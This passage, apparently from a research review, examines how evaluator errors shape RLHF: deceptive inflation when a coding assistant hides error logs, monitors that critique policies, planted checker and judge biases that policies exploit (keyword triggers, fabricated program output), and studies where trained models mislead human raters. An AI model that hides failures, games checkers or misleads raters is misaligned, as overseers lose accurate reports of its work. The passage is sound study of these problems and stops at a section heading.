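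A rater's beliefs are never known exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But the bound on those mistakes becomes very loose when the beliefs are close to creating an ambiguity, as when the rater treats two logs almost identically. When there is an ambiguity, using known beliefs can even lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the rewards that fit the feedback have this effect.

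### Noisy observations

Observations can also be noisy instead of incomplete. A rater might occasionally misread a log, though no part of it is permanently hidden. A method that is given the rater's beliefs can then recover the true returns if the rater reasons correctly and rules nothing out in advance, and if the noise meets another condition. Lang and colleagues point out that this condition on the noise is stronger than it first seems.

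It isn't enough for each kind of output to produce a different mix of signals. Suppose there are three kinds of output and three signals, X, Y and Z. Kind 1 produces X half the time, and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. Kind 2 produces Y half the time, and X and Z a quarter each. Kind 3 produces X and Y three-eighths of the time each, and Z a quarter. The three mixes differ, so a rater who saw many independent signals from one output would eventually work out its kind.

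But kind 3's mix is the average of the other two. If the rater takes one look at each output and considers all three kinds equally likely beforehand, adding 1 point to the values of kinds 1 and 2 and subtracting 2 points from the value of kind 3 leaves every apparent return unchanged. The condition actually needed is that no kind's mix is a weighted combination of the others. Standard RLHF has a more direct problem here, because kind 3's win rate against any other output is always midway between the win rates of kinds 1 and 2, even if kind 3 is by far the best.

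This qualifies the earlier point that repeated questions average out noise. The noise averages out if the rater looks at the same output again and combines the signals, but comparisons that are each based on a single look can leave the same gap no matter how many are collected.

### Modeling beliefs about features

No rater assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model a rater's beliefs more realistically, as a list of features such as "the fix works" or "the code is tidy". The true return is the sum of the features actually present, weighted by their value to the rater. The rater's score is the same weighted sum over the features they believe are present.

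Suppose a reviewer scores two fixes. The reviewer believes the first works but is untidy, and gives it 10, and believes the second works and is tidy, and gives it 12. A method given these beliefs and scores can infer that working is worth 10 points and tidiness 2. If the second fix is tidy but actually broken, the method can correct its score from 12 to 2.

This also covers raters who see everything but can't evaluate it. Lang and Forré give the example of a long mathematical proof, where the rater has the whole text but can't tell whether the feature "correct" is present. The earlier theory couldn't represent this case because it assumed that a rater who saw the full sequence knew its return.

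The rater's beliefs about the features also have to vary enough. If the reviewer believes that every working fix is tidy and every broken one untidy, no set of scores will separate the value of working from the value of tidiness. Lang and Forré prove that the true returns can be recovered if every real combination of features is a weighted combination of ones the rater believes in at some point. The rater doesn't have to be right about any particular output. A reviewer who is always fooled by a certain kind of broken fix can still provide enough information if they know what a broken fix is worth when they think they see one.

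The method requires knowing which features are really present. In the example, that means detecting that the second fix was broken, and the original problem was that the reviewer didn't detect this. Lang and Forré hope that a large pretrained model can supply the knowledge. Its internal features needn't match the human ones exactly, as long as a linear translation connects them in a way that also matches the rater's beliefs about each observation. A developer could then fit a simple readout to predict the rater's scores from the model's internal features when the model is given only what the rater saw, and apply the same readout when the model is given everything.

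This could fail if the model and the rater draw different conclusions from the same partial view. If the model recognizes that a silent log is suspicious and the rater doesn't, the readout will learn to give suspicious logs high scores. Lang and Forré offer the proposal as a starting point and report no experiments. Li and colleagues object that belief models in general require someone to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. A pretrained model might remove that requirement, but it is an open question whether it would track real raters' beliefs closely enough.

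### Withholding information for the rater's benefit

Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that shares the human's goals completely but has to learn what the human wants, in a setting where both see only part of the situation. They show that even this assistant sometimes has to interfere, which means taking an action that gives the human less information than another available action with otherwise the same effects.

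One reason is that an assistant can communicate by withholding information. Suppose a program prints two warnings, and the assistant knows which one matters but can't send a message. If it suppresses the unimportant warning, a user who knows it does this learns more than they would from seeing both. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always some best combination of assistant and human behavior in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if individual actions would count as interference. But that combination may require the human to follow an unnatural convention.

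An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to learn their preferences. If the human simply picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant can control what they see and learn from what they choose. It has no such reason to interfere if the human can just tell it what they want. Finally, people sometimes choose worse with more information, for instance because the extra detail makes a good option and a bad one look similar. An assistant may then hide the detail to get a better outcome.

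The definition of deceptive inflation handles these cases reasonably well because it depends on whether raters overestimate the work, not on whether the policy withholds something. In the model of Emmons and colleagues, interference makes a person who knows the assistant's policy less certain, but that person stays calibrated. In the CUDA example, discarding the error message does harm because the rater, when interpreting a log with no errors, doesn't properly account for how often the assistant hides them.

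### Adding a monitor

Li and colleagues instead supply the missing information. A second model, called the monitor, reads the full record of what the policy did and writes a critique. A fixed verifier checks the critique against the record. If the critique correctly exposes deception, the monitor receives a reward and the policy receives a penalty.

They prove that with a perfect verifier, deception stops being advantageous if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds its extra benefit from the rater's errors. In the CUDA example with a 50% success chance, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from the rater's errors, and the verifier finds a hidden failure half the time, so a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure satisfies the condition. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since any penalty above 2 points would already make open logging the better choice for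 the policy.

An imperfect verifier can also work. A valid critique should score c points, a correct report of no deception should score 0, and anything else should score −c. If the verifier's average error is always smaller than c/2, the right critique still scores higher than a wrong one. The penalty must also still be large enough after allowing for these errors.

"Always" is a strong requirement because the limit applies to the worst case, not the average. The guarantee therefore covers only verifiers whose errors are small everywhere. A verifier that consistently misses one kind of deception doesn't qualify, even if it is accurate on everything else.

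Li and colleagues also trained small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters) this way on role-playing, question answering with search, and online shopping. They report that the method mitigated deception 26.0% better than the strongest alternative on role-playing, and raised task success without deception by up to 39.8% on the other tasks. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. These results are encouraging, but the monitor saw the complete record, which raters often can't see.

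### What the idealized rater leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume a rater who calculates expected returns over all possible histories and chooses with a fixed amount of randomness, which no person does. They defend the assumption as optimistic, since real raters should do no better, and support this with an example in which no way of choosing helps.

In a version of this example adapted to the coding assistant, the assistant can apply a quick patch, which always works well enough to look fine, or a thorough repair, which is more valuable but occasionally crashes. It can also do something that always crashes. When the thorough repair doesn't crash, the reviewer can't tell it from the patch. If the reviewer prefers the good-looking result to a crash, RLHF selects the patch, because it never crashes. If the reviewer prefers a crash, RLHF selects the action that always crashes. The thorough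 repair never scores higher than both alternatives, whatever rule the reviewer uses and however carefully they reason, because they can't observe which fix produced a good-looking result.

Other simplifications in the model matter more for language models. It has a single rater whose habits never change, while real developers employ many raters who share only some blind spots. It also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues therefore cover an assistant that discards an error message, but not one that falsely tells the rater the installation succeeded. One could count the assistant's report as part of the state, but the rater's belief would then be much harder to specify, because it would have to include how much the rater trusts each possible sentence.

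The two labels also don't measure how much harm a policy does. In one of the paper's examples, raters overestimate the selected policy, but it is still the best one. In another, the selected policy is far from the best, although raters underestimate it. The best action in that example resembles a terrible one, so raters mark it down. An audit that checked only whether raters overestimate the policy would flag the first policy and miss the second.

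Finally, the theorem compares the selected policy with the best possible policy, but developers usually want to know whether training improved the policy they had. Suppose that before RLHF, the CUDA assistant skips the drivers, tries to install CUDA anyway and hides the error. This always fails, with a true value of −6, and a rater with 50% suspicion overestimates it by 3 points. After RLHF, the assistant installs the drivers first but still hides errors, with a true value of 3 and an average overestimate of 1.5 points. The trained assistant shows deceptive inflation relative to the best policy, but it does much better work than the original assistant and misleads the rater half as much.

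## Experiments that plant random and systematic errors

To measure how an evaluator's errors affect a policy, researchers need a task on which they can compute the true reward. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems that involve adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always check the answers correctly. They planted errors in the checker, trained policies against the faulty version, and recorded how often the policies' answers were actually correct.

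The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps. In each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each, so it could not memorize answers. The table shows pass@1, the share of 500 other questions that each model solved in a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
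| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use displayed equations | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

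### Errors that delay learning

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory of Youden's J predicts. But "slowed" understates the effect on OLMo when half of its correct answers were rejected, since it was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays. When the checker rejected answers with displayed equations (formulas set on their own line), the policy stopped writing them, and the checker then made no more mistakes. A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives just as it can learn to trigger systematic false positives, but avoiding the false negatives leaves it with an accurate checker.

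Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of this, using a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but after a longer delay.

Real checkers make similar mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic math checkers, traces most of the errors it found to a trailing period or a newline. A policy that sometimes leaves these out could soon learn to always leave them out. But a policy can't avoid some false negatives this way. If a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

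### Plateau and collapse

The checker that accepted near misses caused accuracy to plateau well short of what the model could reach. By about step 50, almost every answer was close enough to pass, and equal scores left the policy nothing to learn from. Part of the earlier rise may not reflect better arithmetic, because sampling the untrained Qwen model with less randomness was enough to raise its pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%.

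Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy opened its answers with the word and then did the sum as before, usually correctly. Once every answer contained the word, the checker approved everything and learning stopped. Qwen became less reliable, but with 16 attempts per question it still solved 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the perfect checker.

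Rewarding the word "python" left Qwen able to solve only 4.0% of the questions, even with 16 attempts at each. It wrote a short Python program to compute the sum, then made up the program's output because it had no way to run the code.

The checker accepted very few wrong answers when this training began, so its J was high. As the keyword appeared in more answers, the checker approved right and wrong answers alike, and J fell toward zero. Measuring J before training would not have predicted this drop.

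These are cases of exploitation without concealment. Beginning an answer with "Certainly" doesn't make a wrong number harder to see. The made-up program output might mislead a person, but that isn't why it earned reward. The checker would have approved even an openly absurd answer if the word "python" appeared next to it.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues use a quantity they call conditional advantage to explain why one keyword caused a plateau and the other a collapse. It builds on each output's advantage, which is the weight GRPO gives that output (its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread). Here, they calculate the advantage with the perfect checker's scores.

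The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage of all outputs that contain it. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a question and two are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that occurs only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of +1 on this question, while a phrase that occurs in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

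They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. The phrases had appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs. These four show the range of results:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
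| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to occur in correct work, so it spreads as the policy improves. Even if the phrase starts out fairly rare, it eventually appears almost everywhere, the checker accepts everything, and accuracy levels off.

If the conditional advantage is negative, the outcome depends heavily on how common the phrase is initially. "Let me verify" largely disappeared, and the model did about as well as with a perfect checker. "Reason step by" was about twice as common and caused a collapse. That phrase comes from the prompt's instructions, which the policy learned to repeat over and over without answering.

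Frequency may matter so much here because a wrong answer with the phrase earns the same reward, 1, as a right answer without it. In Rad and colleagues' model, the more common of the two then comes to dominate. OLMo was right about 16% of the time before training, so a phrase in 13% of its outputs starts out almost as common as correct answers, while one in 6% starts out much less common.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product is the covariance between the phrase and the true reward within each group, divided by the group's spread and averaged over questions. It measures how strongly perfect scoring would push the phrase up or down at the start of training. But the product can't rank the outcomes by itself, because it is slightly negative for "let me verify", which ended with the highest accuracy in the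 table, and positive for both phrases that caused a plateau. The two factors are more useful separately. The sign of the conditional advantage distinguishes a likely plateau from a possible collapse, and the initial frequency helps predict whether the collapse happens.

Each phrase had only one run, and some runs stopped early, after as few as 186 of the planned 300 steps. No phrase was rarer than 5%, so the experiment provides little information about triggers that a policy almost never produces.

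When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word, so training went as well as with a perfect checker. But it plateaued much lower than the base models did in the "Certainly" experiment, and it collapsed at nearly every tolerance when the checker accepted near misses. Because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, a checker that accepted them gave little extra reward for improving.

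The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but neither model fully collapsed. Qwen got worse at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is defined using only the perfect checker's scores, so the faulty checker's reliability can't change it. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the keyword no longer earns as much as a right answer. At 50% reliability, it earns 0.5 on average, while a right answer still earns 1.

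### A narrower error that did more harm

The checker that accepted near misses accepted those both above and below the right answer. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted only those above or only those below. These checkers accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with them were less accurate, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers usually fall within a few points of their average. If the checker accepts everything from 90 to 110, answers that average 100 are accepted most often, so the faulty reward still favors answers centered on the right one. If it accepts only 100 to 110, a policy that averages 100 is rejected whenever its answer falls slightly low. Answers that average 105 are accepted more often, so the reward teaches the policy to overestimate. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that one-sided acceptance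 pushes the policy toward over- or underestimation.

### Occasional access to a perfect checker

A developer might be able to use a better evaluator for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues tried this by switching to the perfect checker at regular intervals.

With the perfect checker used on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, slightly more slowly, but using the checker on every second step prevented the collapse.

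In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to include the keyword while also doing the sum correctly. The faulty checker then approved every answer, so the policy could learn nothing from it, and almost all of the useful training came from the perfect checker. Using a perfect checker on some of the steps is a cheap fix for a plateau. It is much less attractive for a collapse, because a developer who uses one on half of the steps saves only half the cost.

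### Wrong answer keys

The keyword "python" earned the reward on every question, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key affects only one, so a policy can't learn a single trick that exploits wrong entries across all questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. Earlier researchers had used a set of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to show that the model could improve even if every label was wrong. In a sample of 20 of these answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the set and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

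With every label wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct labels. Rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box gave about the same accuracy, so the wrong labels probably taught it little mathematics. Averaged over five sets of math problems, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five modified training algorithms, including one designed to correct for label noise, failed to recover the accuracy lost when half the labels were wrong.

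Gupta and Joshi list these labels among the errors that a policy can't exploit, but the policy earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong labels than with correct ones. The labels were mistakes it already tended to make, so it could easily produce them. Each label rewarded a different answer, though, which may be why the policy's accuracy fell by several points instead of collapsing to zero.

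Random labels did more damage, although they are even harder to exploit because no policy can predict them. When Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting accuracy.

Zhu and Kang also examined errors that nobody had planted. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, with reference queries written by people. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is a large loss of accuracy from ordinary human error, in models far bigger than those in most noise experiments.

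### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

A small set of unit tests may accept a program that fails on cases the tests don't cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this harms training, using 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with about three tests per task. One group of models trained with these tests, and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

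The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, which Zhang always graded with the larger sets of tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The weak tests therefore made the models look better than they were, but training on them caused little or no measurable loss of ability.

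The rewarded errors also didn't grow. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones made up a roughly constant share of the rewarded outputs over 400 steps. They didn't become more common in 800-step runs with two other small models either. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict fairly well which tasks would reward them. (On inspection, only about half of these programs were really wrong. In the other cases, the fault mostly lay in the stronger tests or the way they were run.)

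Correct programs and wrong programs that pass the weak tests earn the same reward. Some updates still favored wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed was wrong. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually would not pass the tests for another. Zhang found no repeated trick, and the 55 wrong programs on the task with the most verified errors were all different.

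The result is reassuring only for small models, short programs and short training runs. Even the main experiment does not rule out a meaningful loss. Training improved scores on new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a gap of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the improvement.

### Mistakes concentrated on certain comparisons

People comparing outputs may make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such mistakes using simulated robots that learn to walk or run. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of movements, and the researchers flipped 10–40% of its choices. They either spread the flips evenly or concentrated them on certain pairs, such as similar movements or pairs that were hard for the reward model to rank.

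At a 10% error rate, concentrated errors left the robots with a lower true reward than evenly spread ones 83% of the time. The difference was largest in the running task at a 40% error rate, where the robot earned a reward of 309 with evenly spread errors but almost nothing when the errors fell on similar movements that the reward model was also unsure about.

The robots learned through RIME, a method that filters out labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. This filter easily misses a mistake on a pair that the reward model can't rank, because the mistake doesn't contradict any clear prediction. In most settings, at least one method with no filter did better than RIME.

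Concentrated errors can also be less harmful than evenly spread ones. In the walking task with 40% of choices flipped, the robot earned 360 when the flips fell on similar movements and 120 when they were spread evenly. Similar movements usually deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. The difference was larger in a test with an AI evaluator, a small model that compared images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images. Training still worked fairly well, but it failed completely when the same rate of errors was spread evenly.

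The averages come from five runs and vary a lot, so small differences between kinds of noise mean little. The experiment also provides no evidence about deliberate exploitation of the errors.

### Planted judge biases

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers use another language model as a judge and give it a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave such a judge a known bias. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 if its response had a particular feature, which was a set of words, a blessing, praise for the response itself or a certain layout.

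They tested each bias on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions. They considered exploitation to have begun once the bonus noticeably inflated scores and the feature was common among high-scoring responses.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
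| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Blessings | Instructions | | Never |
| Layout | Medical | | Never |

The odds ratio serves much the same purpose as conditional advantage. It compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful ones. Policies generally took longer to find biases with lower odds ratios, though this pattern is only suggestive because they exploited just six biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two went unexploited because the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them.

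Self-praise spread even though successful responses were less likely to contain it. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, "let me verify" had a negative conditional advantage and faded. The form of the reward probably matters. In the arithmetic task, a correct answer received the full reward with or without the phrase, so the phrase became less useful as the policy improved. The biased judge added its bonus to good and bad responses alike, so self-praise increased the reward no matter how good the policy became.

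Once a policy had found a bias, how fast the feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In training, the layout's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't noticeably speed this up.

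The damage also varied with the planted bias. On a benchmark of medical questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Biases that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve responses with a generic opening. In training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on math collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. (Researchers have since tried to harden judges against such tricks.)

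### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This fits the results for "python", which was a very rare source of error at first but ruined the policy, and for Zhang's weak tests, which rewarded many wrong programs with little measurable effect. Their conclusion explains plateaus and collapses better than it explains smaller losses. Zhu and Kang's experiments show that label errors without a common trigger can still reduce accuracy substantially.

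The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results rest on a single run or on one pairing of policy and judge. The arithmetic experiment avoids some of these problems because its questions were new and OLMo showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it covers only one simple task.

The choice of model could easily matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that first trained six models on examples that included about 1.2% cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat and their true performance collapsed. Both were Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size mostly did not cheat.

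The survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found no experiments that trained tool-using agents on long tasks with faulty evaluators. Researchers have audited the graders for such agents and found many exploitable errors, but an audit can't show which of them a policy would learn to exploit.

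## What human raters miss, and what training does with it

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers chose what triggered the errors, whereas human raters make mistakes of their own. Those mistakes can affect training in the same way only if they depend on some property of the output and the policy finds that property. There is good evidence that raters' mistakes do depend on such properties. The most direct evidence that policies find them comes from one study, whose training setup other researchers dispute.

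### Errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in text written by language models. Hidden instructions told the models to write confidently or cautiously, or did not specify a style. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

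| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. A developer who relied on their rankings would conclude that confident answers were the most accurate. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs in each style, so the true differences between styles could be smaller than they look. But chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

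Most of the crowdworkers were attentive. When Hosking and colleagues inserted responses to a different question, raters scored them lower more than 97% of the time. But checking a fact takes more work than noticing that a response is off topic. The researchers told raters to use Wikipedia or Google, but raters earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

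A separate group scored the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered these scores much less than a refusal did. Scores also rose with how assertive an output seemed (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may sound more assertive. If raters overlook errors in confident text, the bias b covaries with confidence, and training should make the policy sound more confident than its accuracy justifies. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect.

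### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

More time may not help raters who lack the knowledge to use it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

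GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. After doing the research, participants became more confident in its answers, even on the 12 questions it got wrong, though their confidence rose less on those.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check each answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which is not a significant difference. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, domain experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

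These people's 74% accuracy is a poor measure of how useful their verdicts would be as a reward. Someone who approved every answer would be right 75% of the time, but the policy would learn nothing from those verdicts because Youden's J would be zero.

Some participants said they found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research. Without a group that did the research first, we can't rule out that the easiest material to find online supported the wrong answer on some questions. Hiding the model's answer would help only with confirmation bias, but the error would be systematic in both cases.

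Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier result. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a language model did better on hard questions than either did alone. In the reanalysis, participants who got factual questions right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. (Harder questions might also have prompted longer conversations.) This strategy scores better than the person or the model alone, but it leaves the model unchecked wherever the person doesn't know the answer.

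### Which inconsistencies are random

Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI models, for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

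The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion. They classified another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

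Non-attitudes are the closest of these to random error. Nothing in the greeting explains why its score changed, so the average of many such ratings should be stable. Constructed preferences can be partly systematic, because a policy can choose wording that makes raters think of one consideration and not another.

The 57% comes from a small set of cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for large contradictions, so it is not an estimate of how much human feedback is random. They classified the cases mainly by judging whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

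Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording, but nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so some of the differences may have other causes.

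The study's most important claim is that less consistent raters tend to rate harm lower. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Part of this pattern could come from averaging. Suppose a request deserves a harm rating of 90, and a rater gives it 90 half the time and answers at random the other half. The random answers average 50, so the rater's overall average is 70, and the rater looks permissive without leaning that way. Similarly, a person who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and looks strict. If most of the requests are quite harmful, random answers alone would produce some of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

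### A test with real raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF changed people's ability to judge a policy's work. They used two tasks on which they could determine the true reward.

The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The policy, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from different AI models.

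The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. The policy was based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. In a pilot study, raters had used an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The QuALITY raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The APPS raters were 10 engineering and computer science students, who had 10 minutes per program and could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

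| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The middle column of percentages covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by the policy failing different questions. The increases in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, are in percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%.

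Raters were poor judges of QuALITY answers even before RLHF. Their error rate was 42.9%, which corresponds to a J of roughly 0.14 because about half of the answers were correct. After training with the task-specific reward model, J fell to roughly −0.17, which is worse than chance. Compared with the policy before RLHF, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, as defined in the theory of partial views.

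The raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written by the trained policy, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors more convincing.

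### How the wrong answers changed

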